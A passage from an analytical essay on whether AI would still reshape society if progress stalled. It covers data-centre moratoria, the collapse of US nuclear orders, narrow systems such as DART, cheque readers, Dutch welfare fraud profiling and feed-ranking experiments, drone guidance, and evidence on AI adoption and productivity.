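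By early December the elections had changed few rules except local ones. The new governors and Congress do not take office until January, and Texas resumed issuing permits two weeks after the vote. More state pauses are likely. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that the state's governor-elect has promised an executive order on her first day and that legislators are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months. One legislator says colleagues called the idea "dead on arrival" in July.

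A national halt is much less likely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March that would stop new data centres until Congress passed a law requiring government review of AI products before release. S&P Global (2026) thought the bill's vagueness suggested it was for show. Only 16 per cent of the winning congressional candidates counted by Data Center Watch support a ban or moratorium at any level of government (*Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026), and Trump could veto a national one.

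New rules on who pays for the grid may matter for longer than the pauses. From January, Virginia will require large users to sign 14-year contracts and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. Alphabet can afford this, but a developer without a tenant may not be able to.

### Nuclear power as a precedent

American nuclear power is the best-known case of an industry that stopped expanding amid public opposition. Utilities ordered reactors in large numbers from the mid-1960s, reaching a record 41 in 1973, and the government expected about a thousand to be running by 2000. But utilities ordered only 13 between 1975 and 1978, and none for the next three decades. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978, and nearly half of the about 250 ordered in all.

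Reactor orders had already stopped by March 1979, when the accident often blamed for this happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident did make the reactors then under construction slower and more expensive to finish, but costs had been rising for years. The US Energy Information Administration later found that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average three times their original estimates, after adjusting for inflation. The earliest cost about twice the estimate, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost nearly four times as much as estimated.

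Historians and other researchers disagree about the main cause:

- *Regulation.* The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that constantly changing safety rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.
- *Cost and management.* Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, in *Light Water* (1978), blamed manufacturers and governments for treating hopeful cost estimates as facts. A study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues in the journal *Joule* (2020) traced more than half of the rise in costs from 1976 to 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers, though regulation can increase those too.
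- *Weak demand.* Electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in ten years. After the oil crisis of 1973 it grew by only 2 or 3 per cent. At 2.5 per cent, a utility that had planned for twice the demand would need only 28 per cent more.

Delays and high interest rates made each other's effects worse, so nobody can say exactly how much each was to blame. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion to build a plant and spends it evenly during construction. If construction takes six years and the interest rate is 6 per cent, the utility owes about $1.2 billion at the end. If construction takes twelve years and the rate is 12 per cent, it owes about $2.1 billion.

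Weak demand and expensive borrowing explain the timing best. Utilities also cancelled coal plants in these years, which reactor regulations can't explain. Regulation probably explains more of what happened to reactors already under construction. Occasionally, local opposition alone was decisive. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was finished at a cost of nearly $6 billion, but the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant closed in 1989 without selling power commercially.

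Existing projects also kept the nuclear industry growing long after orders for new reactors stopped. American reactors produced more than twice as much electricity in 1990 as in 1980. Data centres take one to three years to build, rather than the ten years a reactor took, so a halt in new approvals would affect computing power much sooner.

The comparison with nuclear power is weaker on demand. Utilities cancelled reactors when they had more capacity than they needed, whereas companies that rent out AI computers are largely sold out. AI could also keep improving with few new data centres, though more slowly, because better algorithms let the same computers do more.

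The largest difference from nuclear power is that AI work can move easily. France built more than 50 reactors while American orders collapsed, but American utilities could not buy their electricity. A company that can't build in Texas can train a model in another state or abroad and sell it to Texans over the internet. Once someone publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computers can run it anywhere. This weakens any local or national slowdown, and gives politicians a reason not to attempt one that competitors abroad won't join.

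Moving a data centre requires power, staff and chips at the new site, and the American government restricts exports of the best chips. Production of these chips also depends on a few suppliers, above all TSMC in Taiwan and ASML, a Dutch company that makes essential machinery. Governments that agreed to slow AI could therefore limit its computing power more easily than a single state can by refusing building permits.

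## Narrow AI systems with large social effects

Many of the AI systems that already help to make decisions about people need very little computing power, so even a complete halt to new data centres would hardly affect them. For example, a program that only scores benefit applications can run on an office computer and still affect a whole country.

Narrow AI systems have large social effects when an institution with power over people applies the same decision rule to all of them. Suppose a benefits office receives a million applications a year. Spending half an hour on each would take officials 500,000 hours, a year's work for about 300 full-time staff. A program can score all of them overnight for almost nothing, so the office can check everyone and send only the suspicious cases to its staff.

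At that scale, even a small error rate affects many people. Suppose 1 per cent of a million applicants cheat, and the program flags 80 per cent of the cheats but also 5 per cent of the honest applicants. It would flag 8,000 cheats and 49,500 honest people, so 86 per cent of the people it flags would have done nothing wrong. These honest applicants lose an afternoon if the office only asks for another document, but some can't pay the rent if it stops their payments first.

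A family that one official treats badly may do better with another, but a program makes the same mistake about everyone in the same position. Similarly, Waymo's cars all had trouble at once when San Francisco's traffic lights failed.

### Two successes from the AI winter

The US military used a narrow AI system, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), during the Gulf War, as funding for AI research was shrinking. According to Hedberg (2002), Ted Kral of BBN Technologies, an American research company, had the idea for DART while the army was moving troops and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia. The developers built a prototype in eight weeks, and military planners had it by early 1991. DART checked whether the available ships and aircraft could carry out a transport plan. Planners could then change the plan and test it again quickly.

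Victor Reis, the director of DARPA, claimed that DART repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. According to other accounts, the savings reached that level by 1995. Reis had an interest in a large figure because his agency had paid for the research, and there seems to be no published calculation behind it. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative alone cost about $1 billion, though not all of that went on AI. To repay a sum of that size, DART would have had to save 1 or 2 per cent of the roughly $61 billion cost of the Gulf War. That is possible, but transport was only part of the cost. There is much better evidence that DART was useful than that it repaid DARPA's whole investment in AI.

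Banks adopted neural networks in the same decade. In 1998 Yann LeCun and three colleagues described a system that read the amounts on cheques. It located the amount, divided it into possible digits, and used a neural network to score each one. If no reading was clearly the best, it passed the cheque to a clerk. On a test set of 646 printed business cheques, it read 82 per cent correctly, got 1 per cent wrong and rejected 17 per cent. Banks began using it in 1996, and it soon read several million cheques a day. At the test rates, three million cheques a day would produce about 2.5 million correct readings, 30,000 mistakes and 510,000 cheques for clerks. Handwritten cheques are harder to read, so the real results were probably worse, but the system was still useful because it left doubtful cheques to clerks.

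### The AI effect

Few people today would call a cheque reader AI. This is an example of the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably. A well-known version, attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, critics said it had merely searched through huge numbers of moves. Speech recognition and machine reading likewise became ordinary engineering.

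People sometimes have a good reason to stop calling a successful system AI. Deep Blue's methods were of little use for anything except chess, so people who had expected a chess champion to be generally intelligent had to revise their idea of intelligence. But this relabeling distorts the history of the field. If people stop counting each success as AI, mostly failures and unfinished work remain, and the winters look worse than they were. The present boom probably has the opposite bias, because companies have a commercial reason to call ordinary software AI.

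### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs. The tax authorities pay the benefit in advance and reclaim any excess later. In 2013, after years of political concern about fraud, they began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, relying largely on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority:

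1. Developers compared past applications that officials had accepted with those they had found incorrect. From these they derived several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points.
2. The model added up the points for each new application. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.
3. The tax authorities automatically approved applications with low scores.
4. Officials reviewed those with the highest scores, and the authorities suspended payments in the meantime. The officials could not see why a score was high.
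5. The model also adjusted itself as it processed more cases.

A model of this kind can reproduce old prejudices. If officials once checked foreigners more closely than Dutch citizens, they found more of the foreigners' mistakes, and the model learned to predict more mistakes by foreigners. The government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied that the model treated people differently according to whether they were Dutch. Amnesty has the better argument, because a Moroccan applicant is no better off if the model treats a Belgian the same way.

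The penalties were harsh. The authorities could demand all the money back over a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own share. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, they automatically assumed that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and did not allow repayment in instalments.

Poorer families owed more for the same mistake, because the benefit covered up to 96 per cent of their childcare costs, compared with 33.3 per cent for the richest. If childcare cost €1,000 a month, a poor family would pass the €3,000 limit in the fourth month and a rich one in the tenth. After a year the poor family would owe €11,520 and the rich one €4,000. Some families lost their homes, and some couples separated under the strain.

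The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Nobody knows exactly how many families the authorities harmed. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, and the government had paid 19,000 of them at least €30,000 each. It had also compensated about 70,000 children. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the end of 2023, when the compensation scheme closed to new applicants, and officials have since accepted more than half of them as victims.

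The model selected only some of these families, and there seems to be no reliable count of how many. Officials also chose people by hand. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, using an ordinary database search. Managers had a reason to be severe, because the tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of detecting fraud. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of a scandal with many causes, including harsh laws and officials who ignored warnings.

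Rotterdam used a model to rank tens of thousands of people on welfare, which Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained and reconstructed. Being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score. Amsterdam tried to avoid this with a model that used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model sent everyone who scored above 0.56 for further investigation. But its developers had trained it on the results of past investigations, so it could still learn earlier officials' biases. The city dropped the model after a trial.

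In Denmark, one model used nationality to help find people who had moved abroad while still drawing benefits. Amnesty found that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of this model did not involve fraud, according to Fortune (2024). If only 2 per cent of all claimants were cheating, a model that was right 10 per cent of the time would still find fraud five times as often as choosing people at random. Using nationality would still be unfair, and what happens to the people wrongly flagged matters more than the hit rate.

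NL Times (2026) reported in May that a Dutch commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Ranking posts on social media

A social-media feed can show a user only a small fraction of the available posts, so a program has to choose. In a typical system, the program estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, and gives each kind of response a weight:

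score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost)

Suppose a social media feed ranks posts by expected points, with 1 point for a like and 10 for a reply. A pleasant post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.2. An irritating post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.35, so it appears higher in the feed, even if nobody intended to favour irritating posts.

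Critics have long suspected that such programs increase affective polarisation, or hostility towards political opponents. Several large experiments have tested this. The first two columns of the table show who took part and how long the researchers changed their feeds for.

| Users | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,391 on Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Newest posts first | None detected |
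| 21,373 on Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Newest posts first | None detected |
| 23,377 on Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
| 1,206 on X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on | More conservative views on policy and news, but no change in polarisation |
| 3,759 on X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Algorithm switched off | None detected |
| 727 on X, 2024 | 7 days | Hostile political posts moved down | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
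| 529 on X, 2024 | 7 days | Hostile political posts moved up | 2.5 degrees cooler |

Academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on the 2020 experiments. They had expected chronological feeds to reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, but the experiments found no such effect. People with chronological feeds did spend much less time on both platforms, according to George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they saw less abuse and, as UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms in 2020 election* (2023) adds, more content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences.

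*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* measured eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any of them. In another Facebook experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Participants learned less about the news but became no less polarised.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook changed its normal algorithm during the study to hold back false claims about voter fraud. According to Courthouse News, they found that 63 emergency changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent. The study's comparison was therefore partly with a version of Facebook that showed less misinformation than usual. This criticism mainly affects the findings about misinformation, and it doesn't show that the ordinary algorithm would have changed anyone's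 attitudes.

The other limitation is that these experiments can't detect changes in what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, politicians and journalists learn to write angry posts, and a user who switches to a chronological feed still sees them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point and also reports a test with individual posts on Twitter (now X). Compared with posts from a chronological feed, posts chosen by the algorithm made users feel better about their own political side and worse about the other. The test doesn't show whether these feelings last.

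### Why switching an algorithm off may change nothing

An experiment on X suggests another explanation for Meta's null results. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users at random to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became:

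- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not move the other way. Gauthier and his colleagues think this is because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users about 20 per cent more conservative posts and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. Some users then began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing even with the algorithm off. When the researchers checked this explanation, they found that the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm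 contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can have had an effect even if switching it off produces no detectable change. It is weaker evidence that Meta's algorithms had an effect, because Facebook had different content and a different owner, and the X users who had chosen a chronological feed may have been unusual. The effects were modest, but an effect of 5.5 points means that 55,000 people in every million would change their answer if they reacted like those in the experiment.

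The 2024 re-ranking experiment tested the content of posts more directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 American users of X shortly before the presidential election. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked it for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. In one experiment, the extension moved political posts with at least four of these signs down the feed, and in the other it added such posts from other participants' feeds. The study lasted ten days, with the first three left unchanged as a baseline.

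People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees cooler. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer ratings runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The team compares these effects to three or more years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But the final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. *Science* published the study in 2025, and Northeastern University reports final effects of about 2 degrees in each direction.

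Anger and sadness changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. Piccardi's team found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X, but its suggestion that companies could reduce hostility at little cost is too optimistic. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group. This 16 per cent fall could be due to chance, but it would worry a company that earned its money from engagement.

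### Drones that follow a target by themselves

Both sides in Russia's war against Ukraine use huge numbers of small drones, and pilots steer most of them by watching live video. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment. They also estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming often breaks the radio link, as do hills and buildings when a drone flies low.

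Automatic target guidance is meant to solve this problem. The pilot finds and chooses the target, and image-recognition software then follows it and steers the drone for the last part of the flight, even if the link fails. Such software is very narrow, because it tracks an object but doesn't decide what to attack.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. An army needs an average of nearly seven drones for each hit at a success rate of 15 per cent, and 1.3 at 75 per cent. These figures rely heavily on information from Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who want the technology to succeed. No controlled comparison seems to have been published, and the units that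 received the new drones may have had better pilots or easier targets.

Guided drones were also still rare. Bondar estimated that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI, or half of one per cent. Human pilots had therefore done almost all the damage caused by drones up to then. Orders grew afterwards. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year, but that figure doesn't show how many drones hit their targets.

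Both armies also use a simpler alternative to this technology, drones that trail a thin optical cable. Jamming can't affect the cable, and the drones need no AI. Drones can also cause great harm to civilians without AI. United Nations monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon, at a time when pilots were steering nearly all of them.

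### Did the institutions cause these effects?

Each of these systems belonged to an institution with its own aims, so one can object that the institution caused the effects and the software was only a tool. One can test this objection by imagining the same institution with different software.

DART and the cheque readers easily pass the objection's test. Without them, the army would still have gone to Saudi Arabia and banks would still have processed cheques, but more slowly and at greater cost, so the software did little more than save time and money.

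In the Netherlands the objection is mostly right. If the tax authorities had chosen families at random and kept the same penalties, they would still have ruined people over missing signatures, though fewer of those people would have been foreigners. Most of the financial ruin would not have happened if they had kept the model but let parents correct small mistakes. The model caused part of the discrimination and made it practical to check every application. It also made decisions harder to challenge, since even the official in charge could not explain a score.

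The objection fails for social media. In the experiments on X, both groups used the same platform with the same owner, and the researchers changed only how their feeds were put together. The owner chooses what the algorithm rewards, but could not have had this kind of influence without the software, because no company could employ enough editors to arrange a separate feed for each of hundreds of millions of people.

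How much of the drones' effect is due to AI depends on their hit rates. Governments and commanders decide whom to attack, and human pilots had made small drones one of the war's most important weapons before automatic guidance was common. If the higher success rates of automatic guidance hold up in wide use, the software could let an army destroy several times as many targets with the same number of drones.

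## What would still change if AI stopped improving

Few of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance in 2024, so the software could have had far larger effects without getting any better. The same is true of large AI models. If nobody ever released a model better than those of late 2026, more firms would still adopt the existing ones, and firms that already use them would slowly reorganise their work around them. Prices would also keep falling. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 40% a year, as Nesov estimated, running today's best model will cost about a thirtieth as much in ten years.

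### Electric motors in factories

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shaft, and all the shafting turned all day even if only one machine was working. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how electric motors replaced this system in three stages:

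1. *Line shaft drive.* A large motor took the place of the steam engine and turned the same shafts. In some textile mills one motor drove more than a thousand looms.
2. *Group drive.* Each department got its own motor and a short shaft, so it could stop or work late without the rest of the factory.
3. *Unit drive.* Each machine got its own motor. Owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials with overhead cranes, because no shafts were in the way.

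Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. They provided less than 5 per cent of the power capacity for machinery in American factories in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and about 78 per cent in 1929. Plenty of factory owners considered electricity and still chose steam until about 1910, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

Replacing the engine alone saved little. Group drive typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal, but fuel was at most 3 per cent of production costs, so total costs fell by less than 1 per cent. Rearranging the factory helped much more. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who often got 20 to 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These manufacturers were early enthusiasts, so the average factory probably gained less.

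David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, blame the delay mainly on the cost of scrapping factories that still worked. American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. Higher wages contributed to this along with motors. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to use labour well.

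Factory electrification isn't an exact precedent for a technology that stops improving, because motors improved and electricity became cheaper during these years. But most of the gain came from giving each machine its own motor, which a few manufacturers had already done before 1900, a generation earlier.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*. Measured productivity dips when firms start to adopt a major technology and later rises well above its old level. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and their employer takes five of them off production to redesign the work. Output falls to 95, and measured productivity falls by 5 per cent, because official statistics mostly don't count a better way of working as something the firm has produced. When the five return and the new arrangement yields 115 units, measured productivity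 jumps. A useless technology would cause the same dip, though, so weak productivity figures today are not evidence of a later rise.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their account, researchers develop a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, and the pace of the last is the hardest to predict. A later guide in their newsletter of the same name gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

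The guide also forecasts slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly, so a halt would change its forecast very little. According to the guide, the forecast is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but a halt would remove that possibility.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues instead that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that two months is too short for anyone to change how they work, and that almost a year after ChatGPT's reasoning models were released, less than 1 per cent of its users chose them on a given day. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are from before the agents of 2026, and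 GPT-5 has since made reasoning much more common by switching it on automatically. They still show that many people can use AI without using it much.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau widened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function. This immediately raised the share, so results from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

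With the new question, 18 per cent of firms reported using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Weighted by number of employees, the share was 32 per cent, because large firms use AI more. In a government study described by TechInformed, the share of firms was just over 21 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. In August, it ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. AI use is far more common in industries such as information and finance than in farming, transport and construction, according to national data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

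An increase of three percentage points in about five months is roughly seven points a year. At that pace, 78 per cent of firms would use AI in about eight years, whereas electric motors took 20 years to go from 25 to 78 per cent. But this comparison overstates AI's relative progress, because a firm counts as a user if somebody there asked a chatbot one question in two weeks, while the figures for motors measure how much of the factory's machinery they could drive. Firms' plans suggest steady growth rather than a surge. Between December and May, 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

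### Estimates of the productivity gain

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, assumes that AI raises productivity by the share of the economy's tasks that it affects multiplied by the average saving in those tasks. The calculation has four parts:

- AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their value.
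- It would pay to use AI for about 23 per cent of those within ten years.
- AI cuts the labour cost of such a task by about 27 per cent, judging by experiments with writing and customer support.
- Labour makes up about 53 per cent of the cost of these tasks.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

The gain is about 0.66 per cent in total after ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same approach but estimates a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035, more than twice as much. The main difference is the first assumption. The paper counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half its activities, and concludes that AI could substantially affect 40 per cent of the economy. Replacing 20 per cent with 40 in Acemoglu's formula gives 1.3 per cent, which accounts for most of the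 gap. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used still more generous figures in the same formula in 2024, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's.

If models stopped improving, the 23 per cent share of exposed tasks worth automating would be the easiest of these figures to change. It comes from a study of computer vision based on costs at the time, and falling prices would make AI worthwhile for more tasks. If AI were worthwhile for every exposed task, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 2.9 per cent, or 5.7 per cent with Penn Wharton's estimate of exposure. A much larger gain would require bigger savings per task, like those factory owners got when they rearranged their machines instead of just replacing the engine.

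*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the estimate can't support claims about the whole economy because it leaves out the most important ways AI could raise output. The formula covers savings on existing tasks but not new products or faster scientific research. The criticism is fair, but a halt would weaken it somewhat, since models that no longer improved would probably contribute fewer discoveries. Even so, scientists have barely begun to use today's models.

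### More code, fewer young programmers

AI has changed programming more than any other work, but the output of finished software has grown much less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan described their study in September 2026 in "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?".

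A simple bottleneck could explain a gap of this size. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed for a release, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 79 per cent as long as before, and a team can release about 27 per cent more. Teams could narrow the gap by reorganising reviews and tests, even without a better model. That wouldn't create demand for the extra software, however, and the flat downloads suggest that some of it has few users.

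The evidence on jobs is more disputed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford use payroll records to compare workers in jobs where AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with workers in other jobs. In their August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread job losses.

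Sceptics suspect that technology companies hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford team's original study controlled for anything that affected all jobs at a firm equally, which rules out a general hiring freeze as the cause but not a firm's decision that it had too many programmers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers with official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024 and cover workers of all ages, so they don't contradict a later decline among beginners. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that American unemployment was below 5 per cent and that employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

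AI probably explains part of the gap for young workers, but nobody has shown how much. The gap could widen even without better models, because employers often reduce staff in a role by not replacing people who leave. If a fifth of a firm's junior staff leave or get promoted each year and the firm replaces only half of them, the number of junior staff falls by about 10 per cent a year, or 41 per cent in five years.

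### What could make people use AI less

*Prices could rise.* OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about twice its revenue, so it would have had to roughly double its prices to break even, assuming it kept all its customers. But some of those costs are for developing new models, and a company would have little reason to keep spending on that if it could no longer make better ones. Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, and many would leave if free access ended. The number of users could then fall steeply, while businesses that save a lot of money with AI kept using it.

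*AI providers could fail.* A business that had built its software around a failed provider's model might have to switch to another and repeat its tests, because two models rarely respond to the same instructions in the same way. Switching would still be much easier than replacing a fleet of robotaxis. If another company bought the provider, it would have good reason to keep a popular model running.

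*Liability could deter firms.* In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger about a discount. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that AI projects stall when organisations leave individual employees to judge the output and answer for mistakes. If courts or insurers made mistakes more expensive, firms would probably withdraw AI from medical or legal decisions first and keep it for drafts that someone checks.

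*Users could lose trust.* The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. A year later its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had reduced quality, and Klarna started hiring people again, though it kept the assistant. A sudden loss of trust could do more damage, because thousands of firms use the same few models and one serious flaw could make many of them stop using AI at once, as in California's freeway ban on Waymo.

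Of these four, only a sudden loss of trust seems likely to reduce AI use quickly across many industries. The others would mainly eliminate uses that were barely worth the money or the risk.

### Models that anyone can keep running

If a developer has published a model's weights, making it an "open-weight" model, copies still work even if the developer fails. Other companies can sell access to the same model, which keeps any one of them from charging much more than the cost of computers, electricity and staff. A government can forbid businesses to use the model but can't delete every copy.

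Running a large model yourself is expensive, though. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, and it needs more memory while running. Six AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could not hold it. Most small firms would rent such a machine. A model with 30 billion weights takes up only 15 gigabytes and fits on a good home computer, but it is less capable. The owners of the best closed models could also still withdraw them.

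A frozen model also goes out of date. Its training data doesn't cover later laws, prices or software, so someone has to supply current information, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. A language model needs less upkeep than DEC's XCON did, because it can process a new manual when a user asks about it, but someone must still check that it uses the manual correctly.

Open weights don't protect against lawsuits or a loss of trust. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it after the supplier goes bankrupt, but if the model makes a harmful mistake, the hospital may have no supplier to share the blame.

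## What the cases have in common and what they say about the future

In most of the earlier declines, working systems survived the loss of funding. The Oak Ridge laboratory, for example, kept Georgetown's translation program after the research money had gone. A hospital that kept running its own copy of a model after the supplier failed would be in much the same position.

| Case | Promise | Who paid | What failed | What fell | How long | What revived it |
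|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, US | Useful translation in three to five years | Three government agencies | Raw output was slow to read and costly to correct | Money; some systems stayed in use | About 20 years from 1966 | New methods, then the web |
| Basic AI, Britain | General-purpose robots | One research council | General methods could not handle large problems | Money; work on the robot Freddy | 1973 to about 1982 | A national programme, after Japan announced its own |
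| Neural networks, first wave | Machines that learn to recognise what they see | Mainly the US Navy | Nobody could train several layers | Money and researchers | Mid-1960s to 1986 | Back-propagation |
| Neural networks, second wave | Networks that find useful features themselves | Universities and companies such as AT&T | Networks with many layers trained badly | Interest; cheque readers kept working | 1990s to 2012 | Bigger data sets, video-game chips, better methods |
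| Expert systems | Programs as good as professionals | Governments and large companies | Rules cost too much to maintain | Money, sales and interest | From 1987 to 2000 or the 2010s | Neural networks |
| Self-driving cars | Robotaxis in big cities by about 2020 | Carmakers, technology companies, investors | Rare situations, accidents, owners' patience | Money at many firms and Cruise's service; the best system improved | About 2018 to 2024 | Owners who kept paying |
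| Rethink's factory robots | Safe robots that anyone could teach | Private investors | Too imprecise for many jobs | One company; competitors kept selling | Closed in 2018 | Large AI models and Chinese public money |
| Large AI models | Systems that do most intellectual work | Technology companies, lenders, shareholders | Nothing decisive so far | Share prices | Since October 2026 | |

### The shared pattern

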